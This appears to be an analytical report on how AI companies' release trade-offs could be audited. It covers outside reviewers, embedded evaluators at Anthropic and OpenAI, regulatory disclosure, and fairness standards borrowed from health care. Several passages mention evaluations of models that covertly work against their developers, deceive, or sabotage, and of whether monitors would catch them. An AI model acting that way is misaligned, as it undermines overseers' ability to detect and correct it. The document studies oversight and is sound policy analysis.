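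| UK guidance | Yes, including rejected approaches and priorities | The organisation, and the regulator if it asks |

None of these rules would give the public everything an auditor of model B needs. The UK guidance comes closest on content, but a company that follows it can keep the whole record private. SB 53 has the strongest publication requirements, and California can fine a developer that violates its own framework, but few decisions would violate a framework that leaves the final choice to executives' judgment.

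### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review of its Risk Reports in the limited circumstances described earlier. Anthropic must choose reviewers who know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead and who do not depend entirely on AI companies for their income or reputation. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. Reviewers receive every section of the report, redacted only where the law or the protection of Anthropic's legal rights requires it, though several reviewers may divide the sections among them.

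Reviewers must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also judge whether each redaction in the public version reasonably balances the company's interests and the public's. They must not reveal confidential information, but are otherwise free to publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

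The policy lets reviewers see Anthropic's main trade-off, because each Risk Report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, and a reviewer could disagree with that judgment. But the tasks the policy lists for reviewers mostly concern risk, and none requires them to examine the benefits or the options Anthropic rejected. The policy also does not entitle reviewers to see the internal criticism that goes to the board. METR did receive some for an earlier review, and it lists a draft of an internal review among its evidence, along with five redacted passages and answers to more than two dozen questions.

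The outside review also comes late, because reviewers get the report up to a week after the executives approve it and send it to the board and the trust. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments could appear more than a month after the executives' approval. Anthropic usually seeks some informal outside feedback before approval, and says it will try to hold the full outside review before the board's review.

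Employees may be better placed to notice that a written reason was not the real one. At least 200 of them must receive the full report, and staff can anonymously raise suspected breaches of the policy. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check, which covers only whether it followed its procedures. The reviewers could confirm that the executives signed a risk-benefit judgment on time without assessing whether the judgment was good.

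### Evaluators with desks inside the company

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their firms. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains the problem this was meant to solve. Outside testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before release, whereas some of the worst risks arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally. Apollo Research does this kind of work and so benefits from the change, but its point about timing also applies to trade-offs, because by the time a model is finished, the company has already made many of the choices an auditor would want to question.

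Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like" access. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the team's six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

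This is a large change from the terms of METR's earlier work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. For the review of automated research that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just information in a narrow list of categories. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

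OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their different tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish some findings. The other two groups have described their terms in more detail.

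| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
| Question | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would anyone notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour? |
| Redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
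| Other limits on publishing | Nothing based on conversations with employees, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. Its full findings, including the parts that the public can't read, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees OpenAI's safety work and has some power over the company.

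In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says its right to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work is essential to the agreement. This right matters most for the rule about conversations with employees. If an engineer told the assessors that managers had chosen a launch date before the safety tests began, but the assessors found no document to prove it, they could publish the claim only if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused, they could still report the refusal and how it limited their conclusions.

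Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. They also fall short of GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which recommends continuous assessments and detailed reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so the terms may change.

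None of the four OpenAI assessments is meant to judge whether a model's benefits justify its risks. The assessors will check facts on which such a judgment depends, such as whether the company's monitors would catch a deceptive model. These checks are useful because a trade-off based on a wrong estimate of risk can't be trusted. But an assessor could confirm every risk estimate without judging whether OpenAI should have given up more capability to reduce the risk. METR's team at Anthropic works alongside the people who argue about such questions, so it is more likely to see those arguments.

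### Whether a guest can act as an examiner

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR stays at Anthropic's invitation.

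Gyges questions METR's independence, quoting its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. Anthropic's rules for formal reviews exclude people with family, romantic or household ties to anyone at the company, but don't mention past relationships or friendships. METR relies on donations for funding, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It publishes any conflicts of interest that it can't remove.

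The criticism that evaluators lack authority is harder to answer. METR can embarrass Anthropic with its findings, but it can't stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions. To find out whether the findings have influence, an outsider would need to see cases where an evaluator objected and the company changed its plans. Anthropic and OpenAI could record each objection with its date and their response, which would also give auditors the dissenting views they need.

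### Reasons that the losers could accept

Health services have worked on a similar problem for longer, because they can't afford every treatment and the patients who lose out deserve an explanation. Some services score treatments with multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA). In *Combining A4R and MCDA in Priority Setting for Health*, Daniels (2018) reports a standard criticism that this approach involves too little attention to whether the resulting decisions are legitimate. A panel can weight cost and benefit consistently and still be unable to justify to patients its right to choose the weights.

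Daniels recommends combining the scores with "accountability for reasonableness", an approach that sets four conditions for a fair decision process:

- **Publicity:** the decision-makers publish their decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance:** fair-minded people, including those who lose out, could accept that the reasons bear on the question.
- **Revisability:** people can challenge the decision, and the decision-makers can change it in response to new evidence or arguments.
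- **Enforcement:** somebody makes sure that the process meets the other three conditions.

Each method makes up for a weakness in the other. Critics call the relevance condition vague because it does not help people choose criteria, but a scoring exercise has to start by choosing them. The four conditions give people outside the panel a way to dispute the criteria and weights.

The conditions fit a release decision fairly well. If the company published its reasons for choosing B over A, someone harassed with B's help might accept the model's usefulness to doctors as a relevant reason, but probably not the company's revenue. Publishing the exchange rate between violations and task score would let that person dispute it, but the company would be obliged to reply only if there were a route for complaints.

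By these standards Anthropic does best on publicity and relevance, since it publishes its reasons and aims to justify risks by benefits to the world. It does less well on revisability. Staff can report breaches and the company often revises its policy, but the public cannot appeal against a release under that policy. Enforcement depends mostly on the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

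A health service's patients usually live in one country and can vote for the government that sets its budget. An AI company lacks this advantage because releasing a model can affect people everywhere. An appeals process for AI would need rules on who could appeal, perhaps starting with organisations that represent groups at particular risk.

### What disclosure can cost

A company that expects outsiders to read its records may write them to protect itself. Its employees might discuss their doubts without recording them. Companies have good reason to worry, given how mock jurors punished carmakers that had put a price on safety. Requiring more documents won't solve this, because a cautious company can fill them with harmless text. An evaluator who sits near the engineers and hears their doubts has a better chance of noticing what the records omit, which is why limits on publishing what employees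 say are important.

Disclosure can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that has to publish every alarming test result can reduce the number by running fewer tests. According to PulseAugur, METR acknowledged this danger, and the danger of leaking information to competitors, in a preliminary note on what companies should share about risks. METR's answer was to disclose different amounts to different people, so a company might send its full results to a government body or a trusted intermediary and publish less. This reduces public embarrassment, but the company could still avoid tests whose results might worry the government. A more direct remedy is to have evaluators who can choose and run their own tests, as Transluce can within limits.

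Some details are dangerous or valuable enough to justify secrecy, but outsiders need someone to tell them which. In March 2026 METR examined five redactions in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It judged that publishing the passages would do Anthropic some harm without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it had a reservation about some of the information in one of them. One passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, but was commercially sensitive. Readers lost more when the public version of the August report left out how close the estimate was to two.

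When an AI company shares secrets with evaluators, attackers can steal them from the evaluators too. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March, and that in May they had searched its systems for weaknesses and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. It also sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename. These precautions reduce the risk, and having evaluators work on the AI company's premises with its laptops probably reduces it further, because less material has to leave the building.

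The parts of a record that matter most for a trade-off are often among the least dangerous to publish. An attacker gains little from learning that a company would accept ten more refusals to prevent one serious failure, or that its head of safety wanted to give such failures more weight. Publishing this could embarrass the company, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy than the risk of helping someone build a weapon.

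Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the usual focus on verifying companies' claims is premature because most are too imprecise to confirm or refute. Cotra, who works with METR, wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. When METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in, it described its methods in an appendix but withheld its prompts and code, so even a committed supporter of openness accepts some limits.

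Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators and make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones. Cotra expects publication to change the trade-offs too, because scientists outside the industry would probably accept a slower pace in exchange for more safety. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but they gain far less from moving fast than a company's employees do.
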